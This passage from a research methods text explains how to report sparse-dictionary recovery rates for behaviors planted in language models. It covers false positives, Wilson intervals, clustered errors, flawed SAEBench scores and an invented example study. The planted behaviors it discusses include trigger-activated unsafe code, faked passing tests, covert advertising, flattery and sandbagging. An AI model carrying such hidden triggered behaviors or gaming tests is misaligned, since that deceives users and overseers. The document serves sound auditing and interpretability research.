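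The blue team did not use SAEs during the game. Afterwards, knowing the answers, Taylor and colleagues applied an SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor could take for signs of sandbagging. But when they ran the original Llama on the same tests as a control, its most active latent had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor relying on the labels alone could therefore have accused the original model too. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

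False positives matter more when few models have a planted behavior. Suppose 1% of models have one, and an auditor flags 90% of those models but also 10% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged models would then have a planted behavior. To measure the false positive rate, an experimenter has to mix models with and without planted behaviors, let the auditor answer "nothing", and not reveal how many of each there are.

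The judge also needs to know how the unplanted models behave. An auditor who reports that an unplanted model flatters its users may be right, because chat models often do. The experimenter should run the model to check, and count the report as a false accusation only if the model doesn't flatter its users.

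## Reporting a recovery rate

After the searches and controls, an experimenter has a table of results and usually wants a single number from it, such as "the dictionary recovered 64% of the planted behaviors". That number is a fraction:

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviors in } B \text{ that meet criterion } c \text{ under search } s}{\text{behaviors in } B}$$

A reader cannot infer $B$, $c$ or $s$ from the percentage alone. $B$ is the set of planted behaviors that count, and $c$ is detection, naming or removal, with a stated threshold. $s$ covers everything the searcher may use, including the prompts, the dictionary settings and the number of latents they may inspect.

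### What counts as one case

A recovery rate can count behaviors, models, dictionaries or single runs. At layer 15 of the 8B Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues trained 12 dictionaries on text with extra triggers and tested each on the French and the German trigger, for 24 tests. If removal means that ablation lowers the switching rate by at least 50 points, four of the 24 tests pass, all in the residual stream.

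| Unit | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that at least one dictionary removed | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Tests of one dictionary on one trigger | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same tests, residual stream only | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Residual-stream tests with a valid ablation | 4 of 4 | 100% |

An experimenter who does several runs per behavior also needs a rule for combining them. In *AuditBench*, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The agent recovered the behavior in both conditions if one successful run is enough, and in neither if more than half the runs must succeed. Averaging the runs preserves the difference, giving recovery rates of 6% and 50%.

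Even with a fixed unit, the cases may deserve different weights. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. In this setup, a dictionary that recovered exactly the most frequent 8% would have a recovery rate of 8% if every feature counted equally, but about 55% if each feature were weighted by how often it occurs. A report on planted behaviors should therefore state how often each trigger occurs in the dictionary's training text.

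### Which behaviors enter the denominator

An experimenter can legitimately exclude a behavior from the recovery rate if training failed to plant it, as with the German trigger in Apertus, because that decision doesn't depend on the dictionary. The experimenter should decide before the search, using only the model's behavior, and report both the number of failed plantings and the threshold for a successful one. A very high threshold keeps only the strongest behaviors, which may be the easiest to find.

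Dropping invalid ablations is different, because the dictionary causes them. Four of the eight residual-stream tests in the table are invalid because the reconstruction alone suppressed the language switch. It stopped the switch completely in two tests and reduced it to 11% and 33% of prompts in the other two. If an experimenter drops these four tests without reporting them, the removal rate rises from 50% to 100%. The worse a dictionary's reconstructions are, the more of its tests are excluded from the denominator. Antoun and colleagues list the invalid runs in a table of individual results, which makes this calculation possible.

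An invalid ablation doesn't prove failure either, since subtracting the latents from the original activation might have stopped the response. It is most informative to report the lowest and highest possible rates. Here, removal succeeded in four of eight tests and the other four were invalid, so the rate lies between 50% and 100%. If the claim is that the dictionary works as an editing tool under the procedure used, the invalid cases should count as failures.

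A recovery rate should separate behaviors used to tune the method from the rest. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their auditing tools on models with six of the 14 behaviors, so a rate over the other eight would better estimate how well the tools work on new behaviors. The rate also depends on the benchmark's mix of training methods. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model, which learned its behavior from documents and was then trained on examples of not confessing. It was 22.2% on the hardest kind, which learned from demonstrations and was then trained with KTO.

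### Uncertainty with few behaviors

If a dictionary recovers 9 of 14 behaviors, the rate is 64%, but a second set of 14 similar behaviors could easily give 45% or 80%. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of behaviors and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

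For 9 of 14, the interval runs from about 39% to 84%. With 90 of 140, it would narrow to 56% to 72%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on the central limit theorem and works poorly for small samples. If a dictionary recovers all 14 behaviors, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that the dictionary would recover every similar behavior, while the Wilson interval runs from 78% to 100%.

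*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For 9 of 14, the Bayesian interval is 38% to 84%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes.

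All these intervals treat the planted behaviors as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers pick behaviors they can describe and train. The intervals therefore don't account for the possibility that behaviors nobody planted are harder to find.

### Repeated runs are not new behaviors

*AuditBench* has 14 behaviors, four Llama models for each and 16 runs per model, or 896 runs for every tool. Suppose an agent always identifies five of the behaviors and never identifies the other nine. It succeeds in 320 of 896 runs, or 36%. The experiment has observed only five successes among 14 behaviors, which gives an interval from 16% to 61%. Treating the runs as independent gives a misleading interval from 33% to 39%. Running the agent another thousand times on these behaviors would narrow the second interval but not the first.

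Real results are usually less extreme, because runs on the same behavior agree only partly. A clustered standard error measures how much they agree:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{i \ne j}(y_{b,i}-\bar y)(y_{b,j}-\bar y)}$$

Here $y_{b,i}$ is 1 if run $i$ on behavior $b$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\bar y$ is the overall success rate, and $N$ is the total number of runs. The added term grows when runs on the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme example, it raises the standard error from 1.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

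Resampling by behavior does much the same without a formula. The experimenter draws 14 behaviors at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and computes the success rate over all the models and runs for each behavior drawn. They repeat the draw and the calculation several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the rates.

With only 14 behaviors, this range is probably still too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, resampling understated the uncertainty and clustered standard errors didn't fully correct the problem. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group of related questions has its own success rate and all these rates come from a common distribution. Here, each planted behavior would be one group. An experimenter who doesn't want to fit such a model can instead score each behavior as recovered or not and compute a Wilson interval over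 the behaviors.

### The best of a sweep

Researchers often train dictionaries with many settings and report the best result. In the Gaperon study, the best of 12 Matryoshka dictionaries for the French trigger at layer 26 reached an F1 of 0.959 after training on enriched text, while the median was 0.057. The best score measures how well the most successful dictionary recovered the trigger, and the median measures how well a typical one did.

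| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Best of the sweep | Can any of these dictionaries recover the behavior? |
| Median of the sweep | What does a typical setting achieve? |
| Setting fixed in advance | What can someone expect who doesn't know the behavior? |

An auditor can't pick the dictionary with the best F1, because computing F1 requires knowing the trigger. So for a claim about auditing, the relevant result is the one from a setting fixed in advance, even if it is much lower.

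Luck also inflates the best result. Suppose an experimenter tests 12 settings on the same ten behaviors, and each setting has an independent 50% chance of recovering each behavior. The best setting will then recover 7.5 behaviors on average, even though all 12 are equally good. Choosing the best setting separately for each behavior inflates the rate even more, just as picking the best of several random seeds does.

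To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the setting on some behaviors and compute the recovery rate on the rest. If there are too few behaviors to divide, the experimenter should report the best and median rates across settings together, with the number of settings tried.

### Two benchmark scores that fail basic checks

A recovery rate can have a clear denominator and a valid interval but still be based on a score that measures the wrong thing. Chanin found this problem in two scores from *SAEBench*, which measure the effect of ablation on a linear probe rather than on the language model's answers.

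Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned from biased data. Suppose every doctor in the probe's training texts is a man and every person in another profession is a woman. The probe can identify doctors by profession or by gender. The experimenter ablates the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on texts in which gender and profession are independent. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation restores:

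$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If ablation raises the biased probe's accuracy from 60% to 75% and the unbiased probe reaches 90%, SCR is 0.5. Kumar's training data pair the year with the unsafe code in the same way.

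Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether a dictionary keeps related concepts apart. The experimenter trains one probe for each of four professions, then ablates the $N$ latents that matter most to one of them. With $D_c$ for the fall in accuracy of the probe for profession $c$,

$$\text{TPP}_c = D_c - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c' \ne c} D_{c'}$$

If the ablation lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 22 points and that of the other three probes by an average of 4, the score for nurses is the difference, 0.18. The final score is the average over all the professions.

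Chanin first scored the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The last column gives the smallest statistically reliable difference between two dictionaries that are each scored once, which is about 3.9 times the standard deviation.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
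| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with ten latents, the usual setting, the mean was 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.010. By the same formula, two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by about 0.04 to be told apart, which is more than the mean score. Differences between training seeds add more noise. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, SCR and TPP with ten latents each ranked a different variant first for every seed.

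The scores also fell during training. TPP with 50 or more latents declined in all four SAEs that Chanin followed through 1.5 billion tokens, and SCR with ten latents declined in two of them. These declines aren't conclusive, because training optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity, and a dictionary could in principle improve at both while getting worse at separating concepts.

The test on synthetic data is stronger evidence against SCR. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from *SynthSAEBench*, with 4,096 true directions and the correct activations, and compared it with 35 trained SAEs. On SCR with ten latents, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of them. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR score and the accuracy of the decoder directions was 0.65 at ten latents but −0.64 at 500. At 500 latents, then, SAEs with less accurate directions tended to score higher.

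The fixed number of latents may be part of the reason. If a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted attribute with one latent, ablating ten removes that latent and nine others, some of which the probe may need. The same could happen when an experimenter always ablates ten latents to remove a planted behavior. Reporting results for several set sizes would show this problem.

On three variants of the synthetic model, the correlation for SCR with ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each variant had only five trained SAEs and one evaluation seed. These results are too limited to establish when SCR works, but they are a good reason not to rely on it.

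### Three tests for any recovery score

These failures suggest three requirements. A perfect dictionary must get the highest score, a random one must score near zero, and a rerun must give nearly the same result. Chanin's two control dictionaries show that a score can meet one requirement and fail another. The first dictionary has a random encoder and decoder, with its threshold set to match the original's L0. The second keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder directions among the latents.

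| Dictionary | Sparse probing | SCR | TPP | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.790 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.790 |
| Random | 0.744 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.694 |

SCR and TPP give the random dictionary scores of almost exactly zero, but SCR fails with the perfect dictionary. Sparse probing gives the random dictionary a score of 0.744, which a reader could mistake for a moderately good result. Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect the probing or interpretability scores because neither uses the decoder, so a good score on either isn't evidence that ablation or steering would work.

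A score with a high floor is still usable if the experimenter rescales it:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{perfect} - \text{random}}$$

If a perfect dictionary would score 1.0 on probing, the trained dictionary's 0.858 becomes 0.45.

Nobody has a perfect dictionary for a real language model, but for a planted behavior the experimenter can imitate its result:

- For detection, they can score an artificial latent that is active on exactly the triggered prompts. Kumar's Backdoor Isolation Score would have given this latent 0.40, which would have revealed the ceiling before the experiment began.
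- For naming, they can submit a paraphrase of the true description as the auditor's answer. If the judge rejects it, some of the failures in the audit are probably the judge's.
- For removal, they can use the original model's answers in place of the ablated model's. The score should then show a complete removal without side effects.

To test whether a result could arise by chance, the experimenter can use a dictionary with random directions or a model without the planted behavior. The rerun should use new prompts and new random seeds, and repeat every step that involves a language model.

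### One invented study, many headlines

Suppose a team tries to plant ten behaviors, each in its own copy of a model, and trains a small dictionary (16,384 latents) and a large one (131,072 latents) on every copy. The following results are invented.

Detection requires an F1 of at least 0.9 on new prompts. Naming requires an auditor to describe the behavior correctly in at least half of 20 runs. For removal, ablation must bring the response rate to within 10 points of the original model's and lower scores on other tasks by at most 2 points. An ablation is invalid if the reconstruction alone stops the response. As a control, the team runs the same searches on the original model, which lacks the planted behavior, using separate dictionaries for that model. In the table, S is the small dictionary and L the large one.

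| Trigger and response | Detected S / L | Named S / L | Removed S / L | Also met in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense phrase: answers in Italian | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | Yes / Yes | Nothing |
| Two words together: a fixed sentence | No / Yes | No / No | Invalid / Yes | Nothing |
| Year in the context: unsafe code | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / No | Detection |
| Misspelled greeting: only praise | Yes / Yes | No / No | Invalid / Yes | Nothing |
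| Tax question: advertises one firm | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / Invalid | Detection |
| Request for feedback: flattery | No / No | Yes / Yes | Invalid / Invalid | Naming |
| One country: changes the subject | No / Yes | Yes / No | No / Invalid | Detection |
| Long conversation: growing enthusiasm | No / No | No / No | Invalid / Invalid | Nothing |
| Impossible programming task: faked tests | No / Yes | No / No | Invalid / Invalid | Nothing |
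| Rare emoji: refusal | Planting failed | Planting failed | Planting failed | Not tested |

Nine behaviors remain after the failed planting. The team could truthfully report any of these rates:

| What counts as recovered | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion, with either dictionary | 8 of 9 | 89% | 57% to 98% |
| Detection, large dictionary | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
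| Removal, large dictionary, valid ablations only | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| Detection, large dictionary, not met in the control | 4 of 9 | 44% | 19% to 73% |
| Removal, large dictionary, invalid counted as failure | 3 of 9 | 33% | 12% to 65% |
| All three criteria, large dictionary | 1 of 9 | 11% | 2% to 43% |

"Sparse dictionaries recovered 89% of planted behaviors" and "a sparse dictionary recovered 11% of planted behaviors" are both correct descriptions of this study. A rate of 0% would also be defensible, because no behavior meets all three criteria with the small dictionary.

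The large dictionary detects seven of the nine behaviors and the small one detects four, but this difference also isn't enough to show that the large dictionary is better at detection. Both were tested on the same behaviors, so only the three on which they differ are informative, and the large dictionary detects all three. If the two were equally good, one of them would detect all three by chance a quarter of the time.

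### A proposed reporting template

There seems to be no standard format for reporting recovery rates, so the template below is a proposal. It is filled in for the invented study, assuming the team wants a monitor for known triggers and chose the large dictionary before the search.

| Line | Example | Reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion and threshold | Detection, F1 of at least 0.9 on new prompts | A dictionary can meet one criterion and fail another |
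| Count and unit | 7 of 9 behaviors | A percentage hides the sample size and the unit |
| Plantings | 10 attempted, 1 failed the behavior check before the search | Readers can see that the dictionary didn't influence the exclusion |
| Invalid tests | None for detection | Missing tests can inflate the rate |
| Dictionary | 131,072 latents, one seed, fixed in advance; L0 and training text stated | Each of these can decide whether a latent forms |
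| Search | All latents scored on one sample, the best one tested on another | A wider search finds more real matches and more chance matches |
| Interval | 45% to 94%, by behavior | Repeated runs don't add behaviors |
| Controls | 3 of 9 also detected in the original model | Some latents predate the planting |
| Score check | Artificial perfect latent 1.00, best random latent 0.20, same 7 behaviors on a rerun | The score itself may be faulty |
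| Results by behavior | The full table | Readers can apply a different criterion or denominator |

For a naming claim, the controls line should also include the same auditor's success rate without the dictionary. For a removal claim, it should include the effect of ablating comparable random latents. If there is only room for one sentence, the team could write that the large dictionary had detectors for seven of nine planted triggers, and that the same search found detectors for three of those seven in the original model.
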